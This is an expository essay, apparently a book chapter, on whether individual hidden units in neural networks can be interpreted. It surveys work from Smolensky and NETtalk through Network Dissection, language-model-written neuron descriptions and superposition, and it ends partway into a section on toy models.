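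The rain unit fits the brothers' description of a mixed unit, since both cloud and pressure affect its activity, but it stands only for the chance of rain. Cloud affects the unit as evidence of rain. A plot of activations would not reveal this. Even among days that all turned out wet, the unit would be more active on the cloudy ones, so an observer might conclude that it partly represents cloud. An intervention could settle the matter. If someone raises the unit's activation directly, the rest of the network should behave as though rain is likely, whatever the sky looks like.

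Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that some networks carry out statistical inference of this kind. In a commentary printed with the article, the psychologist Richard Golden cited Cox (1946), who showed that degrees of belief must be conditional probabilities if they are real numbers and never conflict with the laws of logic. True and false are then the two ends of the scale. Golden added that the statistical interpretation had been formally proved only for a small class of networks, so we can't assume that a given trained unit outputs a probability.

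### Two features in two units

Mixed activity needs a different test. Suppose a network has two units, one that outputs a + b and one that outputs a − b, where a and b are two quantities in some domain.

| a | b | Sum unit: a + b | Difference unit: a − b | Half the total of the two units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

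The sum unit has an activation of 4 in three of the four rows, although a is different in each. The difference unit has an activation of 0 both when a is 2 and when a is 3. Neither unit alone reveals a. But half their total always does:

½[(a + b) + (a − b)] = a

Subtracting half of the difference unit's activity from half of the sum unit's gives b in the same way. Both units are as mixed as possible, but together they still give the exact value of each feature.

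A fixed weighted combination of units like this is called a direction, because it defines a line in the space whose axes are the units' activations. Experimenters can also test directions by intervention. Adding 1 to both units raises the recovered value of a by 1 and leaves b alone. Adding 1 to the sum unit and subtracting 1 from the difference unit changes only b. Ablating a single unit is much less informative here. Holding the difference unit at zero makes the recovered values of a and b both equal (a + b)/2, which distorts each value without erasing it. An experimenter who ablated units one at a time would find damage to both features and might conclude that the network has no separate representation of either.

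The example also shows that a unit is mixed only relative to some list of features. If a and b are the length and width of a rectangle, the sum unit gives half the perimeter, and the difference unit shows how far the rectangle is from being square. Someone who started from perimeter and squareness would call both units pure and a unit for length mixed. The brothers used a list of features people ordinarily notice, such as generation and nationality, but did not say why a network's units should be judged by it.

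### When the recovery fails

Each unit gives one equation, so recovering two features takes two units. With three features and two units, infinitely many combinations of the features could produce the same activations, so the method requires at least as many units as features. The units must also mix the features in different proportions. If one computes a + b and the other 2a + 2b, the second adds no information. If they compute a + b and a + 1.01b, recovery is possible in principle, but b is 100 times the difference between the two activations, so an error of 0.01 in either activation changes the estimate of b by 1.

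The other assumption is that the code is linear, meaning that each activation is a weighted sum of the features. Sigmoid units apply a nonlinear function to that sum, but a researcher can recover the total input x from the activation y as ln[y/(1 − y)]. The next layer does not reverse the function this way, because it only adds up weighted activations. The sigmoid curve also flattens near its ends, so total inputs of 10 and 12 give nearly identical activations of about 0.99995 and 0.99999.

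Features can also combine in ways that no weighted sum can undo. Let a and b now be features that are either present (1) or absent (0).

| a | b | Unit on if exactly one is present | Unit on if b is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each unit is on in half the cases where a is present and half the cases where it is absent, so neither unit correlates with a. Together, however, the two units determine whether a is present, because it is present exactly when they differ. No direction can separate the cases with a from those without it. The patterns with a present, (1, 0) and (0, 1), average (½, ½), and so do the patterns with a absent, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any weighted sum of the two units therefore has the same average in both groups, so it cannot be above a cut-off for every case in one group and below it for every case in the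 other.

So mixed units, taken together, can still have an exact reading, sometimes one that a search for directions would miss. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether trained networks have such readings; that requires studying the networks themselves.

### Subsymbols and cups of coffee

Smolensky agreed with the Dreyfuses that a single unit does not usually stand for an everyday concept, but he thought the network still had meaning. He called the activity of one unit a subsymbol. It corresponds to a feature finer than anything people have a word for, while an everyday concept corresponds to a pattern over many units. In one of his examples, a network that forms the past tense of English verbs, the features include "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which describes three neighbouring speech sounds. A unit for this feature depends on three properties at once,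 yet a phonetician could say exactly what it stands for. However, the network's designers chose these features for its inputs and outputs, so the example does not show that training produces such units.

Features below the level of ordinary concepts are not unique to neural networks. In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) point out that psychologists had long analysed speech sounds and much else into features. The existence of such features therefore favours neither networks nor symbol systems.

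Smolensky's best-known example began with Pylyshyn's suggestion, at a conference in 1984, that a network's representation of coffee could be found by subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. Smolensky imagined units for features such as an upright container with a handle, a hot liquid, a burnt odour, a brown liquid with a flat top, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. The subtraction removes the handle. What remains represents coffee, but only as it is found in a cup. Starting from a can with coffee, a tree with coffee or a man with coffee would leave a different remainder.

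Some algebra shows what is happening. Let a be 1 if there is coffee and b be 1 if there is a cup. The activity of all the units together, h, can then be written as

h = h₀ + a·p + b·q + ab·r

where h₀ is the activity with neither, p is the pattern that coffee adds by itself, q is the pattern that a cup adds by itself, and r is whatever appears only when the two occur together, such as brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the cup without coffee from the cup with coffee leaves p + r. Without a cup, coffee adds only p.

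In the example with the sum and difference units, r is zero. An increase of 1 in a adds 1 to both units whatever the value of b. Both units mix the two features, but neither feature's contribution depends on its context. Units can therefore mix features without the context dependence that the brothers' argument requires. They objected to the idea that intelligence rests on context-free elements, and a network of thoroughly mixed units can have such elements in the form of directions.

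Smolensky thought the concept of coffee was still useful for describing a network, even though its pattern depends on context. The coffee patterns have a family resemblance, and he argued that what they share causes their similar effects on later processing. A description in terms of concepts is then approximately right, as Newtonian mechanics is about a world that obeys quantum mechanics, but an exact description has to refer to individual units. In another commentary, Dietrich and Fields replied that the precision of the conceptual description depends only on effort. Given a fixed assignment of patterns to concepts, the equations for the units are enough to calculate that description to any desired precision. This is true, but it assumes that a fixed assignment exists, and the coffee example suggests that the assignment may need a separate entry for every context.

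Smolensky invented the coffee features, so his example cannot show how large r is in a trained network. In his reply to the Dreyfuses' commentary, he granted that the representations networks develop for themselves "tend to be much less context-free" than his example suggests, but he gave no measurements.

### Groups of units in NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg's *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987) contains one of the most detailed analyses of a trained hidden layer at the time. Their network, NETtalk, learned to read English text aloud. They gave it seven letters at a time and trained it to produce the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units (29 for each letter position), 80 hidden units, and 26 output units for properties of speech such as voicing, vowel height and stress. The version they analysed had learned the 1,000 most common English words and got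 95 per cent of the sounds right.

The results for single units support the Dreyfuses. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few units had a clear interpretation, including one that responded only to vowels, but most "participated in more than one regularity".

Sejnowski and Rosenberg then looked at the whole layer. They listed 79 correspondences between a letter and a sound, such as the letter *c* pronounced as in *cat*, and averaged each hidden unit's activation over every occurrence of each correspondence. Each correspondence then had 80 averages, one for each hidden unit, which defined a point in an 80-dimensional space. A clustering program grouped nearby points, then grouped the groups, until it had arranged all 79 in a tree.

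The main division in the tree separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Vowel correspondences that shared a letter tended to fall together, while consonant correspondences were grouped more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and the two researchers could not find units in different networks that had the same function. But the three trees had the same hierarchy, apart from some details.

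This is good evidence that a layer of mostly mixed units can have a readable, recurring organisation, but weaker evidence that the network developed that organisation on its own. The training targets already treated vowels and consonants differently, with output units for vowel height and with stress levels marked only on vowels, so the hidden layer had to encode the distinction in some form. Clustering also produces a tree from any set of points, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg do not report a comparison with an untrained network. Averaging hides the variation that Smolensky's coffee example is about, because the pattern for hard *c* could change a good deal from word to word and still average to a single point.

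### Comparing one network's space with another's

The philosopher Paul Churchland built a theory of meaning on results like these in *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989) and elsewhere. On this theory, known as state-space semantics, a pattern of activity gets its meaning from its position in the space of possible activations. Two concepts are similar if their positions are close. Single units matter only as the axes of the space, so the theory doesn't require them to be interpretable individually.

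Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that Churchland's theory does not explain how two people, or two networks, could mean the same thing. A position in a space is a list of coordinates, and coordinates are comparable only if the axes are the same. If one network has 80 hidden units and another has 120, their positions have different numbers of coordinates. Positions in two networks of equal size are still not comparable unless the networks' axes correspond. Churchland could say that two axes correspond when they represent the same property, but he would then need to explain what each axis represents, which the theory was supposed to do. In his commentary on Smolensky, Michael Dyer had made the related practical point that one network generally cannot decode the patterns another has learned.

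Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000) by comparing the distances between hidden patterns instead of their positions. Their method gives two networks the same inputs and measures, within each network, how far apart the hidden patterns are for every pair of inputs. The two lists of distances have the same length however many units the networks have, so they can be correlated. They trained networks to classify colours, using different input codes and different numbers of hidden units, and found that the networks arrived at similar arrangements of hidden patterns.

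The sum and difference units show why this works. Suppose one network has a unit for a and a unit for b, and another has the sum unit and the difference unit. If two inputs differ by Δa and Δb, the squared distance between them in the second network is

(Δa + Δb)² + (Δa − Δb)² = 2(Δa² + Δb²)

which is always exactly twice the squared distance in the first. The two lists of distances correlate perfectly, although every unit in one network is pure and every unit in the other is mixed.

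However, two networks can also have the same arrangement and respond to different things. If every round object in a set of pictures is smooth and every angular object is rough, a network that responds to shape and one that responds to texture would group the pictures the same way. Neuroscientists now widely use the comparison of distances, which they call representational similarity analysis. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues attribute some contradictory findings about brains and artificial networks to researchers wrongly inferring similar mechanisms from similar arrangements. Laakso and Cottrell therefore answered the objection that different spaces cannot be compared, but they did not show that matching arrangements are enough for matching meanings. Their result does not meet Fodor and Lepore's demand for something that ties the space to the world.

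### Bands of activation

In all these replies, meaning belongs to groups of units rather than single units. But Istvan Berkeley, Michael Dawson and colleagues found that some mixed units can be interpreted individually. In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (1995), they trained a network to recognise the type of a simple logical argument and whether it was valid. They then plotted each hidden unit's activation for every argument in the training set. The activations fell into narrow bands with gaps between them, and the arguments in a band usually shared identifiable properties. Berkeley and colleagues could interpret almost all of the bands.

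A unit's activity can be graded and mixed and still show exactly which features are present. Suppose a unit computes a + 2b, where a and b are features that are either on (1) or off (0). Its activation can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value corresponds to only one combination of a and b. With equal weights, the unit would have only three levels, and the middle one wouldn't show which of the two features was on. A unit's average response to a feature can therefore be a poor guide to what one can learn from its exact activation.

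The result has a limited range. Berkeley's units had a bell-shaped activation curve instead of a sigmoid, so a unit was highly active only when its total input was near a particular value, which may make separate bands more likely. The inputs were also built from a few discrete parts. With many continuous features, the bands would probably overlap and disappear.

### Mixed selectivity in brains

Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about real neurons. *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Horace Barlow's classic case for readable single neurons, proposed that perception depends on a small number of active neurons out of a very large population, and that each active neuron stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Barlow allowed for graded activity in these neurons, suggesting that a higher firing rate expresses greater certainty that the thing is present.

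Many neurons proved hard to label in Barlow's way, especially in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and working memory. Mattia Rigotti, Omri Barak and colleagues examined this in *The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks* (2013), using recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects one after the other and had to remember them in order. Depending on the version of the task, they then either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or picked out the two objects from a larger display. The 12 possible sequences and two versions of the task gave 24 conditions.

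Many neurons responded to mixtures of the first object, the second object and the task version. When Rigotti and colleagues altered the data to remove each neuron's average preference for one of these variables, such as the task version, they could still recover that variable from the population's activity. Similarly, neither on-or-off unit in the earlier table has an average preference for a, but together the two units determine it.

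They also found that the mixing was useful. A weighted sum of a unit for a and a unit for b cannot detect whether exactly one of the two is present. If a third unit is on only when both are present, its activation is ab, and the weighted sum a + b − 2ab is 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. Units that combine features in this non-linear way allow whatever reads them to make more distinctions, and the recordings contained a great variety of such combinations. That variety fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This fits the idea that the brain depends on the mixing, although whatever caused the mistake, such as a lapse of attention, could also have reduced the variety.

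This evidence partly supports the Dreyfuses and partly counts against them. It suggests that mixed units are a sensible way to build a flexible system, so a network under pressure to perform well may have few units whose meanings people can name. But Rigotti and colleagues decoded familiar features from a population of such neurons.

### The version that survives

Part of the objection still holds, but only for units considered individually. If several features affect a unit and different combinations of them produce the same activation, that activation does not reveal which features are present, and naming the unit after any one of them is a mistake. This was true of most hidden units in NETtalk, according to Sejnowski and Rosenberg's description. The Dreyfus brothers had no comparable evidence about Hinton's network, and evidence of mixing would not have been enough unless they had also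 shown that the activations were ambiguous.

Mixed units alone don't support their wider doubt that patterns across units also fail to pick out fixed features. Interactions would also have to be strong, so that what a feature adds to the pattern changes substantially with context. In the notation of the coffee example, r would have to be large compared with p for most features of the domain. Inspecting single units cannot show whether r is that large.

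## How many single units can be read?

The Dreyfus brothers wrote that most of the nodes in Hinton's network could not be interpreted. Nobody can check this, because Hinton printed the weights into only 12 of the network's 30 hidden units. Researchers have since counted readable units in much larger networks. Their results range from about three quarters of a layer to fewer than one unit in a hundred, and depend heavily on what they accepted as a reading.

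### Two famous units

In one of the best-known early examples, from 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network, without sentiment labels, to predict the next character in product reviews. They found one unit that tracked whether the review was favourable. By fixing the unit's value while the network generated text, they could make the text positive or negative, which supported their interpretation of the unit.

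In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image classifier that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. No ordinary word covers both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, so this unit is a good example of what the Dreyfus brothers had in mind.

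People remember these two units because they are striking. Anyone searching a network with thousands of units will probably find a few very clear cases and a few very muddled ones, so we can't infer much from either example about what proportion of units can be read.

### Matching units to regions of images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a way to score every unit in an image network against the same list of labels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, applied it to more networks. All of them are convolutional, which means that each unit applies the same weights at every position in an image. A unit therefore produces a whole grid of activations for each image, called an activation map. The method has five steps:

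1. Collect images in which people have marked where each feature appears. The collection used here has 1,197 labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes.
2. Run all the images through the network and find the level that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and keep only the regions above that level.
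4. For each label, divide the area that is both active and marked by the area that is either active or marked. This ratio is called intersection over union.
5. Give the unit the label with the highest ratio, as long as the ratio is above 0.04.

The ratio combines the first two of the four tests from the opening section. Let p be the share of the unit's active area that lies on the feature, which measures "only when", and let q be the share of the feature's area that the unit covers, which measures "whenever". Then

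intersection over union = 1 / (1/p + 1/q − 1)

If p and q are equal, each needs to be only about 0.08 to give a ratio of 0.04. A unit can therefore be labelled "dog" even when about 92 per cent of its active area is on something else and it misses about 92 per cent of the dogs.

That cutoff is low, but not quite as low as it sounds, because a unit's active regions cover only 0.5 per cent of the total area by construction. If a feature covers 5 per cent, a unit active only within that feature can't score above 0.1, and a unit whose active regions fall at random would score about 0.005. Zhou and colleagues report that moving the cutoff changes how many units get a label but not how the networks rank.

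Zhou and colleagues also had raters look at the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and write a short description. Other raters then judged whether the description was valid, and the unit counted as interpretable if they judged that it was. For the interpretable units, raters also voted on whether the automatic label described most of the patches.

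| Convolutional layer of AlexNet | Units with a valid human description | Share of the layer | Number described as objects | Votes in favour of the automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 22 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 109 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 127 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 114 | 71% |

Raters could describe 882 of the 1,376 units, or 64 per cent. By this standard, most units in AlexNet are readable. But the raters saw only the patches that activated each unit most strongly, so they could not see what else it responded to.

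### Are units any better than random directions?

A few years before these counts, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that meaning belongs to the space of activations as a whole and not to single units. They took a network trained on handwritten digits and picked out the images that activated a given unit most. These images looked alike, and seemed to share something like a round stroke at the bottom. Then they did the same for random directions, each of which mixes all the units in the layer, and those images looked alike too. They found the same result for AlexNet.

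If so, a person could name a unit, just as they could name any other line through the space, but the name would not reflect anything special about how the network is organised.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They rotated the layer, replacing its units with 256 random combinations of them at right angles to one another. The sum and difference units discussed earlier are a small example of this. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can be adjusted to undo it exactly. When they retrained the layers above, the network reached 51.7 per cent accuracy with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it.

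The rotation reduced the number of distinct features that matched some unit by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations reduced it less. The number also fell in ten repetitions on each of two other versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects.

The two groups probably disagreed because they used different tests. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye from the handful of images that most activated each unit or direction. A trained layer tends to give similar images similar activations, so the top images for almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the top images for a rotated combination of units looked like the work of a consistent head detector, but the combination matched heads less well over the whole dataset. Szegedy and colleagues therefore showed that top images are weak evidence for a reading, but not that units are no better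 than random directions, which turned out to be false for AlexNet.

The rotation result also supports the Dreyfuses' most modest claim, that a network doesn't need readable units to classify well. The rotated network classifies scenes just as well with a fifth as many readable features.

### Longer labels

Network Dissection can only use the labels on its list. A unit that responds to something not on the list will look unreadable or be given the closest label. This is a problem for the fourth test, which is whether a rival reading fits equally well.

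Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, widened the search to combinations of labels joined by *and*, *or* and *not*. They studied the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another scene classifier. The best single label for one unit was "bullring", with a ratio of 0.05. A ten-term formula that included tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts, but excluded football fields, raised the ratio to 0.17. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was only the closest single label available.

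Across the layer, the average ratio rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten terms. Some of this increase is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas still includes the short ones. Even the longer formulas are far from exact descriptions of the units.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination, while 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated features. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas whose terms were related in meaning, such as different kinds of tower, and 28 had formulas that looked like nonsense until one saw the pictures. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle or bus or fire escape" detected vertical rails, which the list had no word for. The other ten picked out a special case, such as water that is not blue.

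A long enough list joined by *or* could describe any unit, which was the Dreyfuses' point about features with invented names. "Cradle or bus or fire escape" differs from an invented name like "dax" because a person who looks at the images can see what they have in common and use it to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Nobody found anything in common among the images for the other 31 per cent of units.

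### Do labelled units do anything?

Overlap with a feature is only a correlation. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) also applied the third test, changing the units' activations. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier, VGG-16, matched 93 different features: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several units often matched the same feature, so more than 93 units were labelled.

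One unit got the label "airplane", although the training data had no such label. As a check, Bau and colleagues used it to pick out aeroplanes in a separate collection of images. With a suitable cutoff it reached 85.6 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on aeroplanes and on everything else. This is impressive for a single unit, but the unit could still fire on many images without aeroplanes. Two of the 1,000 classes in that collection are aeroplanes. If both success rates were 85.6 per cent and every class were equally common, then among 1,000 images the unit would, on average, find 1.7 of the two aeroplanes and give about 144 false alarms. A higher cutoff would reduce the false alarms but miss more aeroplanes.

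Bau and colleagues set units to zero and tested how well the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The intact network scored 81.4 per cent. Without the four units that mattered most, it scored 64.0 per cent, and without the top twenty it scored 53.5 per cent. With only those twenty, and the other 492 removed, it scored 77.7 per cent. The four most important units had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees, which fit a ski resort.

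However, they had chosen these units for their effect and looked at the labels afterwards. A second experiment tested the readings better by choosing units by their labels. In a network that generates pictures of churches, they removed 20 units labelled "tree". More than half of the tree area disappeared from the pictures, while other objects stayed, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Turning on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings, but not to trees or the sky. The labels therefore predicted the effect of changing twenty units together, but this doesn't show that they predict the effect of changing any one unit.

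### Descriptions written by language models

Language models have no marked regions to compare with, and far more units than people can inspect. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore gave the job to another language model. They showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a unit in GPT-2 XL, an older model, along with the unit's activation on each token (a word or part of a word). GPT-4 wrote a short description. In a separate step, GPT-4 received only the description and some passages, and predicted the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations, a, and the simulated ones, s:

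r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²]

where ā and s̄ are averages over all the tokens. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one unrelated to the real activations scores about 0. Large activations count for most. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the simulated ones are 0, 0, 10 and 0, the score is 0.97, although the simulation has missed the response to the fourth token completely.

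OpenAI's announcement of the same title reported descriptions for 307,200 units. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. A later audit found that about 1,700 units, or 0.6 per cent, reached 0.8. The average score was 0.151. Each score is a correlation, and its square is the share of variation that a linear prediction accounts for, which is 64 per cent for a score of 0.8 and about 2 per cent for 0.151.

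On these figures, the Dreyfuses' "most" looks like an understatement. But a low score may reflect a poor description rather than an uninterpretable unit. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and OpenAI found that asking it to look for counterexamples and revise its descriptions raised the scores. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) surveys many later methods that build on the same approach.

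One of them, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), shows that a unit can look unreadable only because its description is poor. The team described all 458,752 units of the same type in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer model from Meta. They generated 25 candidate descriptions at a time and kept the highest-scoring one. The paper prints five candidates for one unit. Four, including "specific terms related to technical information", scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, which said that the unit responded to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

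On a random sample of 100 units, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61. A human expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each unit and could revise the descriptions to improve their scores, which averaged 0.55. Choi and colleagues computed these scores with a simulator they had trained for the task. When they used a larger model without special training instead, the same automatic and human descriptions averaged 0.38 and 0.34. Because the score depends on the simulator, one can't conclude from the difference between 0.61 and OpenAI's 0.151 that newer models have more readable units.

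A unit may also need several descriptions rather than one. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used several language-model agents to split a unit's strongest responses into groups and describe each group separately. They found an average of about 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per unit in the layers they examined of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The descriptions scored between 0.39 and 0.52 for Llama and between 0.55 and 0.66 for the other two. The number of meanings is not an exact count, because it depends partly on how finely the program divides the responses. Still, these units look more like the cat-and-car unit than the sentiment unit, and a short list of descriptions seems to capture part of what they do.

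### What a score is worth

A poor reading of a unit can still score well. OpenAI's test passages for each unit include five that activate it most strongly, and others chosen at random. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested a simple rule on 400 of the GPT-2 XL units. The rule ignored the unit's description and predicted 1 for every token in the five top passages and 0 everywhere else. It averaged a score of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160.

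The released files list the top passages first, so the rule used information that GPT-4 did not have. The result shows that knowing only *which passages* activate a unit, and not which words, lets one predict its activations better than the average description does.

Most of the descriptions do contain something specific to their unit, though it may not be much. Chen also had Jev, a newer commercial model, simulate the same units from GPT-4's descriptions. Its scores averaged 0.197 with the right descriptions and 0.017 when Chen shuffled them among the units.

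### The trouble with top examples

All these methods for language models, like the human descriptions of AlexNet, start from the inputs that activate a unit most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can go wrong. They searched a large dataset for the sentences that most activated a unit in the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google, and found that these sentences shared an obvious pattern. When they repeated the search in a different dataset, they found a different pattern.

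Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets. Each covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, and the sentences in it that activate a unit most strongly may share a property that the unit doesn't respond to. They recommend testing any reading of a unit on several datasets.

Even with a perfect dataset, the top examples leave out most of what a unit does. Choi and colleagues found that units with a large influence on a particular output often had activations below the range their descriptions covered. They also found "bible" units that were active on passages unrelated to the Bible. A description of a unit's strongest responses may therefore be correct but omit the responses that affect the output.

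In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by choosing units differently. They rank units by how steadily each one pushes its layer's output in the same direction across a whole domain, such as computer code or mathematics, so a few strong activations are not enough for a high rank. Suppressing the top-ranked units harmed performance in the chosen domain more than in others. But "useful for code" is a very broad reading, and the ranking does not show what any one unit contributes.

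### Testing the best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran tests similar to the first three on OpenAI's best descriptions. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL units with scores of at least 0.8. For each unit, they wrote sentences containing words that fitted the description, and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the unit. They counted any activation above zero as firing.

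On average, a unit fired for 64 per cent of the words that fitted its description (the "whenever" test), and 50 per cent of the words that made it fire fitted the description (the "only when" test). One unit described as responding to "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday, inactive in one about Thursday, and active in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The cutoff of zero is strict, since a unit with one strong response and many faint ones would do badly, but it does not explain why this unit failed to fire for Thursday.

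Among these 300 units, the original score did not predict the results, because its correlation with a combined measure of the two tests was only −0.1.

Huang and colleagues explain how a description can score perfectly and be half wrong. Suppose GPT-4 describes a unit as responding to the years 2000 and 2001, when in fact it responds only to 2000. The top passages will all contain 2000, as the description predicts. The mistake will only show up if 2001 happens to appear in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is

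1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. A test that deliberately includes 2001 catches the mistake at once.

For the intervention test, they used tasks that the model already did perfectly, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They ran the model on this sentence but replaced a unit's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the unit carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

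They found no task in which changing one unit changed the answer in this way. They then tried groups of units whose descriptions mentioned the same thing, such as numbers, verbs or places. In most tasks, the groups with the highest-scoring descriptions did about as well as groups chosen at random, with numbers the only exception. Units chosen because their activations followed the relevant words did much better, and in the first layer the top 20 per cent of them accounted for 80 per cent of the effect.

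If the information is spread over many units, single-unit interventions can be expected to fail, because the rest of the layer still carries the original year. Their failure does not prove that the descriptions are wrong. But if a unit represents the year, that should affect what the network does, and nobody has found such an effect for these units.

### What the count depends on

The counts differ in both the network and the standard, so their order is not a ranking of networks.

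| Units | Standard | Units that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer of AlexNet | People can describe the strongest image patches | 76% |
| 128 units from the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 | The images fitting a formula of up to ten terms have something in common | 69% |
| 307,200 units of GPT-2 XL | A one-line description scores at least 0.8 | About 0.6% |

The claim that "most nodes cannot be interpreted" is false for AlexNet and ResNet-18 by the standards that Zhou and colleagues and Mu and Andreas used. But both standards are lenient, and neither requires a unit to fire only for its feature. For GPT-2 XL, the claim is true if an interpretation must be one short description that predicts the unit's activity well. Even the units that met this standard often failed when Huang and colleagues tested them on a wider range of words. Very few units in any of these networks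 would probably pass strict versions of all four tests.

Failing to find a description for a unit doesn't show that the unit can't be interpreted, either. The detector of vertical rails and the unit for "ab" would both look unreadable to anyone who hadn't found the right description. Adding more descriptions may make more units readable, but at some point a list of unrelated descriptions only catalogs what activates a unit and no longer interprets it.

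The number of readable units and what they represent also vary by layer, so looking at only one layer could easily give the wrong impression of the rest of the network. In AlexNet, the early layers have more units for colours and textures, while units for objects become common from the third layer on. In VGG-16, units for objects are most numerous in the last convolutional layer, and units for parts are most numerous two layers earlier. The image-generating network has the most labelled features in its middle layers. In Llama, the average description score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises again.

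The number of readable units also depends on how the network is built and trained. Zhou and colleagues found units for the largest number of distinct features in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number in AlexNet while leaving its accuracy about the same. They suggest that the technique makes it easier for the network to represent features as combinations of units instead of in single units. Networks that learned from unlabelled images had many units for textures but few for objects. One that learned to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no units for colour, which it never received as input.

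*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that units in mixture-of-experts language models are much less polysemantic than units in ordinary ones. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into separate blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, so a unit receives a narrower range of inputs and has fewer unrelated things to respond to.

The data can have a similar effect. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) describes simple networks trained on data that fall into separate clusters. A substantial fraction of the active units each specialised in a single cluster, and many of these responded mainly to inputs from it. This supports the Dreyfuses' complaint that Hinton's choice of domain made readable units unusually likely.

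## Why does one unit respond to unrelated features?

A network may have many more features to represent than it has units. If most of those features are absent most of the time, the network can store them as overlapping directions, so that each unit helps represent several features. Researchers call this superposition. It would produce the kind of unit Dreyfus and Dreyfus described, whose activity varies with several features at once. It is also the most widely discussed explanation for polysemantic units like the one that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

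*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows another example, a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seems to respond to dogs' noses and metal poles. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two units from another classifier, ResNet50. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. None of these examples proves superposition, because mixed units can arise in at least three other ways.

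### A network that stores more features than it has units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition can develop in training. Nobody has a full list of the features in a real network, so they invented the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden units, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

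h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

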